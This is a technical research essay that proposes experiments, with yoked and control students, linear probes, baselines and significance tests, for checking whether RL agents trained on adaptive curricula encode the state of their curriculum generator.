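Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, studied an agent with memory whose partners differed in ways it could discover only by working with them. The setting is Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks share a reward for delivering soup. Each partner has one fixed speed for preparing ingredients and another for serving, set by how many time steps it must wait between actions. In training, the researchers drew the two waits independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. For evaluation, they used 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10.

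The trained agent never receives these numbers, but it has an extra action that sets which task the partner works on. Knowing which task the partner does faster helps the agent get more reward, as the payoff condition requires. In training, it was rewarded for soup, with some extra reward for intermediate steps early on and none for modelling the partner. Across five kitchen layouts, it outperformed both a network without memory and a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner. Its partners also spent more time on the task they were faster at.

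To test whether the agent's memory held its partner's speed at each task, the researchers ran the agent with 46 partners in each layout, 20 times per partner. They averaged the hidden state from the start of the episode up to a chosen step, and fitted linear probes to predict the speeds from that average. At the start, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, but their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience of its partner.

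The most important comparison for us is with another recurrent agent trained with the same variety of partners but without the action that assigns tasks. Probes recovered the partner's speeds much less accurately from this agent's hidden state, and did worse on it than on the agent trained with only one partner.

The usual UED student resembles the agent without influence, since it can't change the generator's choice within the episode that determines its return. We should therefore expect its hidden state to contain little information about the generator, but some, because probe accuracy rose during the episode in all three conditions, including the one without influence. For the same reason, "only when it matters" in the paper's title is stronger than the probe results support. The researchers also report that when they made the trained agent faster, it settled on a policy that did not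 depend on its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

A further experiment changed the partner mid-episode. During training, half of the episodes included a switch at a random point. In the test, a partner that prepared ingredients quickly but served slowly was replaced at step 300 of 600 by one with the opposite strengths. In all three layouts tested, soup production recovered after the switch, and the agent moved the new partner mostly onto serving. The average hidden state also moved to the region it occupied in episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner. A similar switch between generators would be a useful test, provided that the student's memory carried over between levels.

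The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received only their own position, their orientation and whatever they were holding. Their partners varied in how often they acted at random. With six new partners per layout, the blind recurrent agent averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. The evidence is entirely behavioural, and an agent could do well with a simple rule, such as doing more of the cooking when soup is slow to appear, without encoding anything as specific as the partner's competence.

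The probe results have several weaknesses that a study of generators would need to avoid. The most serious is that the probe may predict the partner's speed from the agent's own decisions. An agent that assigns fast servers to serving will often encode in its hidden state that its partner is serving, and a probe can use that to predict serving speed. The agent without influence makes no such decisions, so its hidden state lacks this clue. The two agents also had different evidence. For the agent without influence, the program switched the partner's task halfway through the episode, so until then the partner had shown its speed at only one task. Running both networks on the same recorded observations would remove much of this difference.

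The split between training and test data is another problem. The probe was fitted on 16 of each partner's 20 runs and tested on the other 4, so every partner appeared in both sets. It could have learned to recognise 46 individuals instead of finding a general code for speed. Holding out whole partners would distinguish these possibilities, just as a probe for replay scores should be tested on mazes it was not fitted on. The 46 partners can't all have come from the evaluation speeds, since five speeds at two tasks give only 25 combinations, and speeds 2 and 3 appear in both the training and evaluation sets.

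Random numbers are also a weaker baseline than the activations of an untrained network. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this stronger control. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify an agent's opponent from the activations of a network that predicts the agent's own future rewards. They fitted the same kind of classifier to an untrained copy of the network and tested both on 400 new episodes. The classifier was more accurate with the trained network in all three environments. In Kuhn poker, a simplified card game, its accuracy with the untrained copy was near chance, so almost all the information it recovered there came from training.

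Mon-Williams and colleagues also kept only the best of five training runs for each type of agent and layout, so the results describe successful runs rather than typical ones. The partners were frozen networks whose speeds stayed the same regardless of how well the trained agent performed. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn a fixed property of another agent, but it doesn't test whether an agent would learn how a generator reacts.

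### Inside students trained on adaptive curricula

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) comes closer in one respect, because a program selected its agents' training tasks partly by how well the agents were doing. The tasks take place in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent might have to put a black pyramid on an orange floor. The researchers recorded the agent's activations over 30,000 episodes and grouped them with a Kohonen network, which places similar activations near each other on a two-dimensional map without using labels. They then checked whether the groups matched various yes-or-no facts, and counted a fact as present if the groups identified it with a balanced accuracy (which gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight) of at least 80%.

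The activations revealed whether the episode was in an early stage, whether the agent was holding an object, and whether it was earning reward, even though the agent never receives reward as an input. They did not reveal the status of every part of a goal with several alternatives. The researchers concluded that the agent attended mainly to the alternative it was pursuing, which fits the view that agents keep the information they need for their next decisions.

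The labels described only the episode or the goal, not the program that selected the tasks. The team also trained a version of the agent without dynamic task selection, which performed about 65% worse, but they analyzed only the main agent's activations. Even if they had compared the two agents' activations, the large gap in skill would have made it hard to attribute any difference to the task generator.

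One behaviour does seem to reflect how the program built its training worlds, which never contained a pit with no way out. When the researchers made such a pit by hand, the agents fell in and stayed there, which suggests that they assume they can't get trapped. A generator that chose levels at random but followed the same building rule would probably produce the same behaviour, so this is evidence about the training distribution and not about adaptation.

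Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied students under several adaptive curricula, but they tested whether the students remained able to learn. Most of their analysis concerns PLR in Kinetix, whose Small, Medium and Large settings allow increasingly complex machines. They measured the effective rank of the student's activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of their variation. They also measured how similar the activations were across different inputs, and how well the value function ranked situations by the return that followed.

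In the Large setting, all three measures worsened late in training. The student's activations became less varied, and its value function became worse at distinguishing good situations from bad ones. The researchers then limited the size of the value network's weights and had it predict values as probabilities over a set of bins instead of as a single number. Students solved more tasks and earned higher returns with the same curriculum rule. The changes also improved results with ACCEL, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomization.

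None of these measurements requires a label from the generator. Two students' activations could have the same effective rank even if only one student encoded the generator's replay scores, so the study provides no evidence about whether students encode them. The measurements are still useful for interpreting a failed probe, since a probe may fail only because a student's activations have become nearly uniform.

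The stabilised students also changed their own curricula. Under the same PLR rule, the replayed levels had lower positive value loss. The levels' learnability rose in the Medium setting and fell late in training in the Large setting. Two groups of PLR students can therefore differ because of which levels they practised as well as how they learned.

### Why the test is missing

The simplest explanation is that researchers judge curricula by how well the trained agents perform. *DiscoGen* (2026), a system for generating algorithm-discovery tasks, describes UED as a field that trains agents to be robust and to generalise across tasks. Obando-Ceron and colleagues observe that people usually compare UED methods by their students' final performance. They recommend reporting more about the student's internals, but only to show whether it can keep learning. Researchers whose main result is a solve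 rate on unfamiliar mazes don't need to test what the student knows about its generator.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls linear probing a standard method and uses it to examine what driving networks predict about the vehicles around them, so a lack of tools can't explain why so few studies test whether agents represent the curriculum generator. Researchers who probe for knowledge of other agents generally choose agents that share an environment, where one agent's behaviour affects what another should do.

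Standard UED students, whose memory resets between levels, have much less opportunity to learn about their generator and less use for the knowledge. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent designed to learn about an opponent over time. Its network has a fast memory that resets at the start of every match and a slow one that persists from match to match. After each match, the slow memory receives a summary that includes who won. A UED student with a similar slow memory could collect evidence about its generator over many levels, but it would still need a reward that made the evidence useful. I find standard students' limited opportunity and incentive to learn about the generator the most convincing explanation for the shortage of tests, since researchers have reason to expect little from the experiment.

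Probes also need labels. Matiisen and colleagues could label each episode with the landmark a partner reached, and Mon-Williams and colleagues had set the partners' speeds themselves. A replay-based generator has no comparable goal to use as a label. This could explain why nobody has probed for a generator's "intent", but not why nobody has probed for its state, since replay scores and waiting times are numbers that could serve as labels.

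Even so, an experimenter has to check which score the generator used. Obando-Ceron and colleagues say that positive value loss sets replay priority in their PLR experiments, but they list maximum Monte Carlo as the default score function.

The labels also have to be saved during training, because the replay list from halfway through a run can't be reconstructed from the final student without repeating the run. The minimax documentation describes saving the latest model after a set number of updates, and the domain-randomization example in JaxUED organizes its saved models by update step. Neither description establishes whether a PLR run also saves its replay list, so it is plausible but unproven that researchers rarely save generator states.

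Saving the mazes would be easy. A list of 4,000 takes less than a megabyte, at one byte for each of the 169 free tiles in a maze plus a few bytes for scores and times. One or two extra lines in JaxUED's single-file code could write the list to disk.

Computing time used to be a much better reason for not running such tests, and in 2023 Jiang and colleagues still called it a major obstacle for the field. The table lists hours per run for older code, *JaxUED*, and the 2026 maze experiments of Mead and colleagues, who used one Nvidia A40 graphics processor per run. The experiments used different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable. The PLR figures in the first two columns are for the robust variant.

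| Generator | Older code | *JaxUED* | Mead and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 63 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| PLR | 119 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| ACCEL | 104 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| PAIRED | 213 | 1.7 | 23.5 |

Compute is no longer a serious barrier for mazes. Suppose a study needs 20 students from each of these four generators. With the older code, the 80 runs would take 9,980 hours, or almost 14 months on one machine. They would take 104 hours, a little over four days, at the speeds listed for *JaxUED*. At the speeds Mead and colleagues report, they would take about 950 hours, or 40 days on a single processor and far less on several. Mon-Williams and colleagues used 462 processor-hours for their whole study. Compute could still be a barrier in richer environments such as XLand, where the comparisons used 20 billion training steps per agent.

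Finally, researchers may expect a probe to find nothing if the student has no use for information about its generator. A null result is hard to publish because a poor probe or a badly trained student would also produce one. This is a guess, since nobody has documented researchers dropping the experiment for this reason. A probe might still find something, because probes recovered some information about partner speeds even from the kitchen agent that could not influence its partner, and Lambrechts and colleagues found that recurrent networks retained information about variables with no bearing on reward.

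A null result would be more informative if the experiment also included a student that has a reason to track its generator. On the icy road, for example, an experimenter could train one student that sees each icy tile in advance and another that has to judge the risk from the tiles it has already crossed. If the same probe recovers the generator's ice rate from the second student but not the first, a weak probe is unlikely to explain the null result.

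## Training the students and the controls

A full experiment needs an environment in which knowing about the generator helps the student. Jiang and colleagues built a suitable task, Stochastic Fruit Choice, for their study of shifted curricula. The student navigates several rooms and chooses between two fruits, and a hidden parameter of the level determines which is correct. When robust PLR could choose this parameter as well as the room layout, the correct fruit kept switching during training, because switching raised the student's regret. The switching made learning harder, but it lets us describe the generator's state with a single number, the share of current levels in which a given fruit is correct.

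If the generator changes its tendency too quickly, a student will infer the current one too late to use it. A pilot run can show how long each tendency lasts. If necessary, the experimenter can let the generator change its tendency only between blocks of several levels.

Holding the generator's state fixed within a block suits claim 3, that the student encodes the generator's present state. Testing claim 4, that the student anticipates the generator's responses, requires a generator that responds while the student's memory lasts. PLR is poorly suited to this, because one failure changes the priority of one level among thousands. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) tested a simpler generator, Terrain-CL, on simulated four-legged robots. Each patch of terrain has a difficulty from 0 to 10. The difficulty rises a step if at least half of the 32 robots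 on the patch succeed, and falls if they cover less than half the commanded distance. A robot that had learned this rule would expect harder ground after a success. The policy network can't see the terrain, so this expectation could help it choose how to walk. To test claim 4 with Terrain-CL, an experimenter would need to add memory to the network, which has none, and set the difficulty separately for each robot, so that each robot's results determine what it faces next.

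*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) lets the student observe every object's physical properties, which makes memory unnecessary. An experimenter would have to hide one of these properties, such as friction, from the student and have the generator control it.

### Giving the student a lasting memory

The student's hidden state must carry over from one level to the next within a block and reset between blocks. The student's inputs should include its previous action and reward, because without them it may never learn which fruit was correct.

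The experimenter has to do more than switch off the memory reset in existing code. In the replay-based methods of *JaxUED*, a finished episode restarts on the same level, so a student with a lasting memory would mostly learn to remember one maze. The experimenter has to supply a new level from the same generator after each episode. The training algorithm must also be able to credit information stored during one level for success in a later one. *JaxUED* updates the student on stretches of 256 steps, barely more than the 250-step limit for one attempt in the PAIRED maze, so the experimenter needs longer stretches or smaller mazes.

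Suppose that for each block of six levels, the generator makes the red fruit correct with a probability of either 80% or 20%, each equally likely. On the first level the student can only guess, and is right half the time. After seeing five outcomes, an ideal observer correctly identifies which fruit the generator favors 94% of the time, so it picks the right fruit on the sixth level about 77% of the time. If a trained student's choices don't improve over the block, it probably hasn't learned to use its memory, and the experimenter should fix that before probing the student.

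The return should still cover only one episode, even though the student's memory carries over to the next. This setup gives the student a reason to remember the generator's tendency without giving it an incentive to sacrifice reward now for easier levels later.

The negative control is a second student that is identical except that its memory resets before every level. If a probe can distinguish generator states in this student on matched levels with matched actions, information about the generator has leaked.

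### The comparison students

The table lists the students to train. The main student has a generator that responds to it and a lasting memory. The other students also have a lasting memory unless otherwise noted.

| Student | Levels it trains on | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset-memory | Chosen by its own generator | Main | Memory across levels |
| Yoked | The main student's levels, in the recorded order | Main | Responsiveness to this student |
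| Shuffled | The main student's levels, in random order | Yoked | Order |
| Domain randomization | Drawn from a fixed distribution | Main | Adaptation as a whole |
| Other objective | Chosen by a generator that maximises something else | Main | The generator objective |
| Positive control | The main student's levels, with the generator state as an extra input | Yoked | Whether the probe can find the state when the student has it |

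The yoked student is necessary because two students with their own generators would train on different levels, even under the same curriculum rule, and the effect of those levels would be confounded with anything the students had learned about responsiveness. Replaying a recorded sequence of levels is easy. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes being able to reset an environment to any chosen parameters as a core assumption of all UED methods, and *JaxUED* has a function that starts the environment on a given level.

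The closest precedent is the tandem experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An active agent learns as usual, while a passive agent with different starting weights trains on the same batches of experience in the same order. Our yoked student shares only the levels with the main student and chooses its own actions. Acting lets a student discover and correct its own mistakes, which *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes as a self-correction mechanism. A tandem student would lose both this mechanism and the generator's responsiveness, so comparing it with the main student could not separate the effects of the two losses.

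The yoked student also needs its own random seed and starting weights. If it shared these with the main student and trained on the same levels, it would become a copy. Starting one such copy on purpose is a useful way to check the log. If the copy diverges from the original early in training, the log is probably missing something.

Yoking may remove less responsiveness than we want. Two students of the same design tend to find the same levels hard at the same stage, so levels chosen in response to the main student's failures will often match the yoked student's failures too. The experimenter can measure this overlap by computing the replay scores that the yoked student would have produced and correlating them with the recorded ones. If the correlation is high, say 0.9, the yoked student received nearly the same levels as it would have from a generator that responded to it, and we could conclude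 little from finding no difference between the two students.

For the shuffled student, shuffling whole blocks controls for order better than shuffling individual levels. Moving whole blocks changes when in training each generator state appears but keeps the levels within a block together, so memory remains useful. Shuffling individual levels also breaks up the blocks. In the fruit example, the previous level would then be almost no help in predicting the next one, so the student would have no reason to remember it.

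The shuffled student must also train on the main student's levels. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compared a generated curriculum of six environments with random sequences of six, and with the same random sequences sorted by complexity. With the shorter training budget, the generated curriculum reached 100% success, the random sequences 10% and the sorted ones 13%. Sorting added only three percentage points, and neither baseline reordered the generated environments, so the large gap could come from which environments the curriculum contained.

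Domain randomization can be a misleading control in a similar way if its levels are much harder than the generator's. On the Go1, one of Gilewicz and colleagues' robots, students trained with Terrain-CL solved 62.3% of random test levels, compared with 34.9% for students trained on the full range of terrain. But students trained only on random easy terrain, with no adaptation, solved 61.6%. Most of Terrain-CL's apparent benefit on these levels therefore came from easy training terrain, although it still led by 7.2 points on unfamiliar kinds of terrain. The fixed distribution should have roughly the same average difficulty as the adaptive curriculum.

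The experimenter can change the generator's objective, and little else, by keeping PLR's replay list and replacing its score. Gilewicz and colleagues did this with robust PLR, scoring levels once by positive value loss and once by learnability. The two sets of students did almost equally well on the Go1's random levels, at 45.9% and 45.1%. A similar result in our experiment would make a difference in the students' activations harder to explain by a difference in skill. Comparing PLR with PAIRED would change the objective, the way levels are made and probably the students' skill.

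The positive control receives the generator state directly, for example as the current share of levels in which the red fruit is correct. It is better to show this number only at the start of the block and probe the hidden state several levels later, because the probe could read a number shown throughout the block almost straight from the input. If the probe then fails even though the student picks the right fruit as often as the number allows, the problem is with the probe. If the student ignores the number, the task doesn't reward knowledge of the generator enough, and the experimenter should change it before training more students.

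### What to save

*Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026), a study in the game environment Craftax, kept its configuration files, an inventory of checkpoints, complete records of episodes and results for each seed. A test of generator representation also needs the generator's side of the record. At each checkpoint the experimenter should save:

- the parameters of every level since the last checkpoint, in order, including the hidden parameter, which copy of the environment played the level, and whether the student's weights changed afterwards;
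- the replay list with its scores and visit times or, for a learned adversary, its weights and outputs;
- the random seeds for the starting weights, the student's actions and the generator's choices, with the current position in each random sequence;
- the student's weights and the optimiser's internal values, without which training can't resume exactly where it stopped;
- full histories of observations, actions and rewards, including the points at which memory resets.

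The note on whether the weights changed is needed because replay methods play some levels only to score them. In Gilewicz and colleagues' ACCEL runs on the Go1, the students trained on 786 million of the one billion steps. A yoked student that trained on all the recorded levels would train more than the student it was meant to match.

Most of this record is small. A standard *JaxUED* run has 245,760,000 steps, or 30,000 updates in which 32 copies of the environment each run for 256 steps. If every copy gets one level per update, the run uses 960,000 levels, which take about 160 megabytes at one byte for each of a level's 169 tiles. The actions take another 246 megabytes. Observations of 147 numbers, as in the ACCEL experiments, would take about 36 gigabytes, but the experimenter can regenerate them by replaying the recorded actions, because the mazes are deterministic.

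Early and middle checkpoints matter as well as the final one, because the activations of students trained with PLR can become less varied late in training.

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

Suppose a probe correctly reads the generator state on 70% of 1,000 levels for one main student and on 60% for one yoked student. A test that treats each level as independent gives a p-value below 0.00001, which is good evidence that these two students differ. It isn't evidence that responsive generators produce such differences, because two main students with different seeds might differ just as much. All 1,000 results for a student depend on one set of starting weights and one training run, so they count as one observation of the training method. Testing on more levels makes that observation more precise, but estimating how much students vary requires more training runs.

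Results can vary widely between training runs. One version of PAIRED solved an average of 70.3% of levels on the robot W01-TEK, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points over five runs. Gilewicz and colleagues compared per-run averages and did not find this version significantly worse than the best method, which averaged 91.2%. They did find training on random easy terrain significantly worse than the best method, though it averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Because the PAIRED version varied so much, five runs gave little information about how good it was, and the tests don't show that it was better than training on easy terrain.

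With three runs in each of two conditions, a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, all equally likely if the conditions had no effect. Even when every result in one condition beats every result in the other, swapping the two groups gives an equally extreme division, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The lowest possible p-value falls to 2/70 ≈ 0.029 with four runs per condition and 2/252 ≈ 0.008 with five.

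These figures assume independent runs, but a yoked student shares its levels with a particular main student. The appropriate test keeps each pair together and asks how often randomly swapping the labels within pairs would produce so large an average difference. With n pairs there are 2ⁿ ways to swap, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ:

| Runs per condition | Independent runs | Yoked pairs |
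|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

Five seeds are common in this literature, but five yoked pairs can't reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Six pairs can reach it only if all six differences point the same way. Eight can reach it even if one difference points the other way, so eight is a sensible minimum where runs take little compute. The experimenter should also specify in advance that the primary comparison is between main and yoked students, since testing every row of the earlier table would require a stricter threshold.

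### What it costs, and which controls to keep

Training the main student and its six comparison students eight times each takes 56 runs. The table shows how much compute these runs would need, estimated from published running times on a single graphics processor. Rutherford and colleagues timed the mazes and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with changing rules and goals. The Kinetix estimates are for runs of five billion steps, which is Matthews and colleagues' budget.

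| Environment | Hours per run | Hours for 56 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.5–0.7 | 26–37 |
| Four-legged robots, without PAIRED | 0.5–0.9 | 28–50 |
| XLand-Minigrid | 4.7–4.9 | 264–272 |
| Kinetix, small levels | 35 | 1,960 |
| Kinetix, large levels | 70 | 3,920 |

The maze figures are probably too low for this experiment, because a student must learn to use its memory across levels as well as solve mazes. XLand-Minigrid may be a better guide, since its students train by meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards them for adapting to new tasks as they play. Tuning can also take more compute than the experiment. Rutherford and colleagues used 90 tuning runs for PLR and 270 for ACCEL in their robot-navigation task, so it makes sense to start from published settings.

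Another advantage of mazes is that students trained in different ways solve them about equally well, so differences in their activations are less likely to reflect skill alone. In the standard *JaxUED* tests, students trained with domain randomization solved 69% of the test levels, and those trained with the two versions of PLR and with ACCEL solved between 66% and 72%.

If money is short, it is better to drop conditions than to train fewer students in each. Training each of the seven students three times would take 21 runs, and no comparison between two conditions could give a p-value below 0.10. Training eight main students, eight yoked students and two positive controls would take 18 runs and be enough to answer the main question. Two positive controls are enough because they only have to show that the probe works. In mazes, these 18 runs would take about 12 hours at the slowest speed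 that Rutherford and colleagues report, and 18 to 31 hours at the speeds listed for *JaxUED*. In Kinetix, they would take 630 hours for small levels, or about 250 with the two billion steps that Obando-Ceron and colleagues used.

Two useful baselines need no extra training: a student with random weights, and the main student with its memory cleared before each test level. Clearing the memory is a weaker control than training a reset-memory student, because the main student never learned to work without its memory, but clearing it will still expose most leaks.

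The result of the yoked comparison determines what to train next. If the main students encode more about the generator than the yoked students do, the generator's responsiveness made a difference, and the students with another generator objective should be trained next. If the two groups encode the same amount, the information didn't depend on the generator responding to the student that holds it. Shuffled students and students trained with domain randomization are then worth training, because they can show whether the information came from the order of the levels or from the levels themselves.

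## Linear probes for the generator's settings and state

Comparing the main students with the yoked ones requires measuring how much each student encodes, usually by the accuracy of a linear probe. If the probe is accurate, the experimenter checks whether anything simpler, such as the maze currently in view, predicts the label just as well. If nothing simpler does, the experimenter edits the activations to see whether the student's behaviour changes in the way the probe implies.

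### Choosing the label

The weights of PAIRED's adversary are a poor label for a probe. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the mazes the adversary builds. A layer of 256 units has 256! such orderings. A student can't distinguish adversaries that build identical mazes, so the probe would have to predict differences that never reached the student. A study would also have at most a few dozen adversaries, far too few to train a probe to predict thousands of weights.

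It is better to label what the generator does:

| Label | What the experimenter computes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wall density | Average share of free tiles that hold a block | It may describe only the current maze |
| Path length | Average shortest route from start to goal | It tends to vary with wall density |
| Entropy of choices | How unpredictable the generator's choices are | Opposite preferences can have the same entropy |
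| Checkpoint index | The training stage of the saved generator | The student's own skill also changes with training |
| Objective | The score that the generator's code maximises | It stays constant throughout a run |

The labels for wall density and path length should be averages over many levels, say 1,000, drawn from the generator's saved state. If the label is the density of the current maze, the probe only tests whether the student encodes the current level.

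Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the generator's possible choices. In the fruit task, a generator has an entropy of 0.72 bits whether it makes the red fruit correct 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Entropy therefore shows how unevenly the generator chooses between the fruits, but not which one it chooses more often. The share of levels in which red is correct shows both.

To probe for the checkpoint index, the experimenter should run one frozen student on levels from generators saved at different stages. If the student also changed between stages, the probe could succeed by detecting the student's skill.

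Probing for the generator's objective requires a similar setup, in which one frozen student plays blocks of levels from generators with different objectives. If a probe can separate the generators, it has detected a difference between the levels they supply, but this doesn't show that the student expects the generators to respond differently to success and failure.

### Recording activations and fitting the probe

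The main student's memory lasts for a block of six levels. In the sixth level, its hidden state is worth recording just before the first observation, when it can only reflect the earlier levels, and again just before the student commits to a fruit, when it contains whatever the student is about to use. If the network is an LSTM, the experimenter should save both its output and its internal "cell state", because the network carries both forward.

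Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes probes for the hidden subgoals behind recorded behaviour in a grid world. Their accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through a six-layer network. Accuracy fell in networks trained beyond 100,000 steps, which is another reason to probe earlier checkpoints as well as the final one.

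A regularised probe includes a penalty on large weights, which makes it less likely to memorise its training data. For a numerical label, the experimenter chooses w and b to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here n is the number of training records, yᵢ is the label of record i, and zᵢ is its hidden state, rescaled so that each activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training records. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. For a yes-or-no label coded as +1 or −1, replacing the squared error with ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) gives logistic regression.

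The experimenter should choose λ, the layer and the moment on a separate set of development levels, and use the test levels only once. Three layers, two moments and five values of λ make 30 probes, and the best probe's test score would be inflated if the test levels were also used to choose it.

The test levels also have to be new to the probe. ACCEL produces families of mazes that differ by a few blocks, so all the descendants of one maze should go into the same part of the split, along with any rotated or mirrored copies. The same problem occurs in decoding brain recordings. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) found that every model tested had a higher average accuracy when repeated stimuli confounded the cross-validation.

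Each generator run should also fall entirely within either the training data or the test data. If one PLR run happens to replay many mazes with the goal in a corner, and blocks from that run appear in both sets, the probe can learn to recognise the run instead of anything common to PLR generators. With eight saved runs of each generator, the experimenter could fit the probe on six and test it on the other two, using only test levels from families that the probe has not seen.

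### Simpler explanations for a high accuracy

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) reports the share of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common label, (accuracy − majority)/(1 − majority), where "majority" is the accuracy of that guess. If 95% of levels are replays, a probe with 96% accuracy scores only 0.2. The table lists other comparisons and the mistake each can expose.

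| Predict the label from | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| The current raw observation | The probe reads the maze in view |
| The full history of observations, actions and rewards | Information has leaked, or the history contained too little |
| An untrained network's hidden state | Training added nothing |
| The hidden state, with shuffled labels | The split is faulty, or chance is higher than it seems |
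| The hidden state, with a control task's labels | The probe is flexible enough to memorise |
| A domain-randomized student's hidden state | Any competent student would encode as much |
| The student's recent actions | The probe reads the student's own behaviour |

The observation baseline should be as strong as possible. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in a language model's training data, calls for the strongest classifier that surface differences allow. For mazes, the baseline could be a small image-recognition network trained on the student's view.

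The experimenter can train a recurrent network to predict the labels from the full history, which gives an estimate of how much the student could have known. Because of the information limit, a probe that clearly beats a good history decoder suggests a leak. Allchin used a similar check in tasks where an agent had to keep track of a hidden state to earn reward. The same type of recurrent network predicted that state perfectly when trained to do so, so the agents' failures came from how they had learned, not from the network's capacity.

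An untrained recurrent network is a harder baseline to beat than it might seem, because even random weights mix past inputs into the hidden state. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) reports only one setting in which features absent from the training loss were easier to decode from a trained network than from an untrained one.

Shuffling the labels shows what accuracy the whole procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the agent's activations. The experimenter should shuffle the labels of whole blocks, or of whole runs if the label is constant within a run. Shuffling individual records would treat hundreds of related records as independent and make chance results look significant.

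A control task tests how well a probe can do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the probe could learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the language model.

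Their recipe has to be adapted for levels. If each level gets a random label and the split holds out whole levels, no probe, however flexible, can beat chance on the control task. The random label has to depend on something that appears in both parts of the split, such as the goal's tile.

The domain-randomized student should be about as skilled as the main student and should process the same recorded observations and actions. If a probe does equally well on both students, training with the adaptive generator probably did not add the information the probe decodes.

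Recent actions matter because a student that has learned to expect the red fruit may already be walking towards it. The kitchen study by Mon-Williams and colleagues has this weakness, since an agent's own task assignments could reveal its partner's speed. The experimenter can fit a probe to the actions alone, and can also feed every student the same random actions. Allchin similarly probed agents on random play, and the main conclusion held.

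### Labels that vary with something else

High selectivity doesn't rule out that a probe is using only the number of walls. If PLR's mazes usually have more walls, such a probe can do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property, but that is too generous here.

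*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why accuracy can't reveal the problem. Let T be 1 if PLR supplied the maze and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the maze has many walls and 0 otherwise. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives PLR mazes 1 or 1.5 and other mazes 0 or 0.5, so both probes rank every PLR maze above every non-PLR maze. But only the second probe's output can change when we add walls without changing the generator.

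Klein found large differences of this kind among probes on two language models. Some of the probes were trained to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies, using data in which gender matched the usual occupation 90% of the time. In one of the models, changing only the gender in a biography moved the scores of equally accurate probes by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when the training data no longer linked gender to occupation. The equivalent for mazes is to train the probe on data in which both generators supply equally many mazes at each wall count.

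A shuffled-label test can also check whether a probe relies on one suspected variable. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a label depended partly on a step's position in a chain of reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the real labels among steps at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes at the main layers did better than their controls. We could similarly shuffle generator labels among mazes with the same number of walls. If the probe does no better with the real labels, it has found nothing beyond wall count.

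Removing the suspected variable from the activations afterwards is riskier. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning in a language model with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after they used regression to remove the effects of the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length. But each kind of reasoning came from its own data set, so removing the source also removed the label, which guaranteed part of the drop. The same would happen if we removed the effect of the generator run when each run had only one label. Removing wall count makes sense only if both generators produce mazes across the same range of wall counts.

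### Matched levels after different histories

The most decisive check varies only the earlier levels and keeps the current level the same. The experimenter runs the frozen main student on five levels from generator A and then on a chosen sixth level, clears the student's memory, and repeats the run with five levels from generator B and the same sixth level. Because the student's inputs include its previous action and reward, the experimenter should set these to the same values at the start of the sixth level in both runs. In each run, the experimenter records the hidden state after the first observation of the sixth level, before the student acts.

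Any predictor given only the sixth level must give the same answer both times, so it is right once in each pair, or 50% of the time. A probe on the hidden state can do better only if that state retains information about the earlier levels. Clearing the memory before the sixth level should make the two hidden states identical, which gives a quick check for leaks.

The probe for this test should also be fitted on matched levels, using different mazes from those in the test. A probe fitted on ordinary levels may depend mainly on wall count and fail this test even if the hidden state contains useful information about the history.

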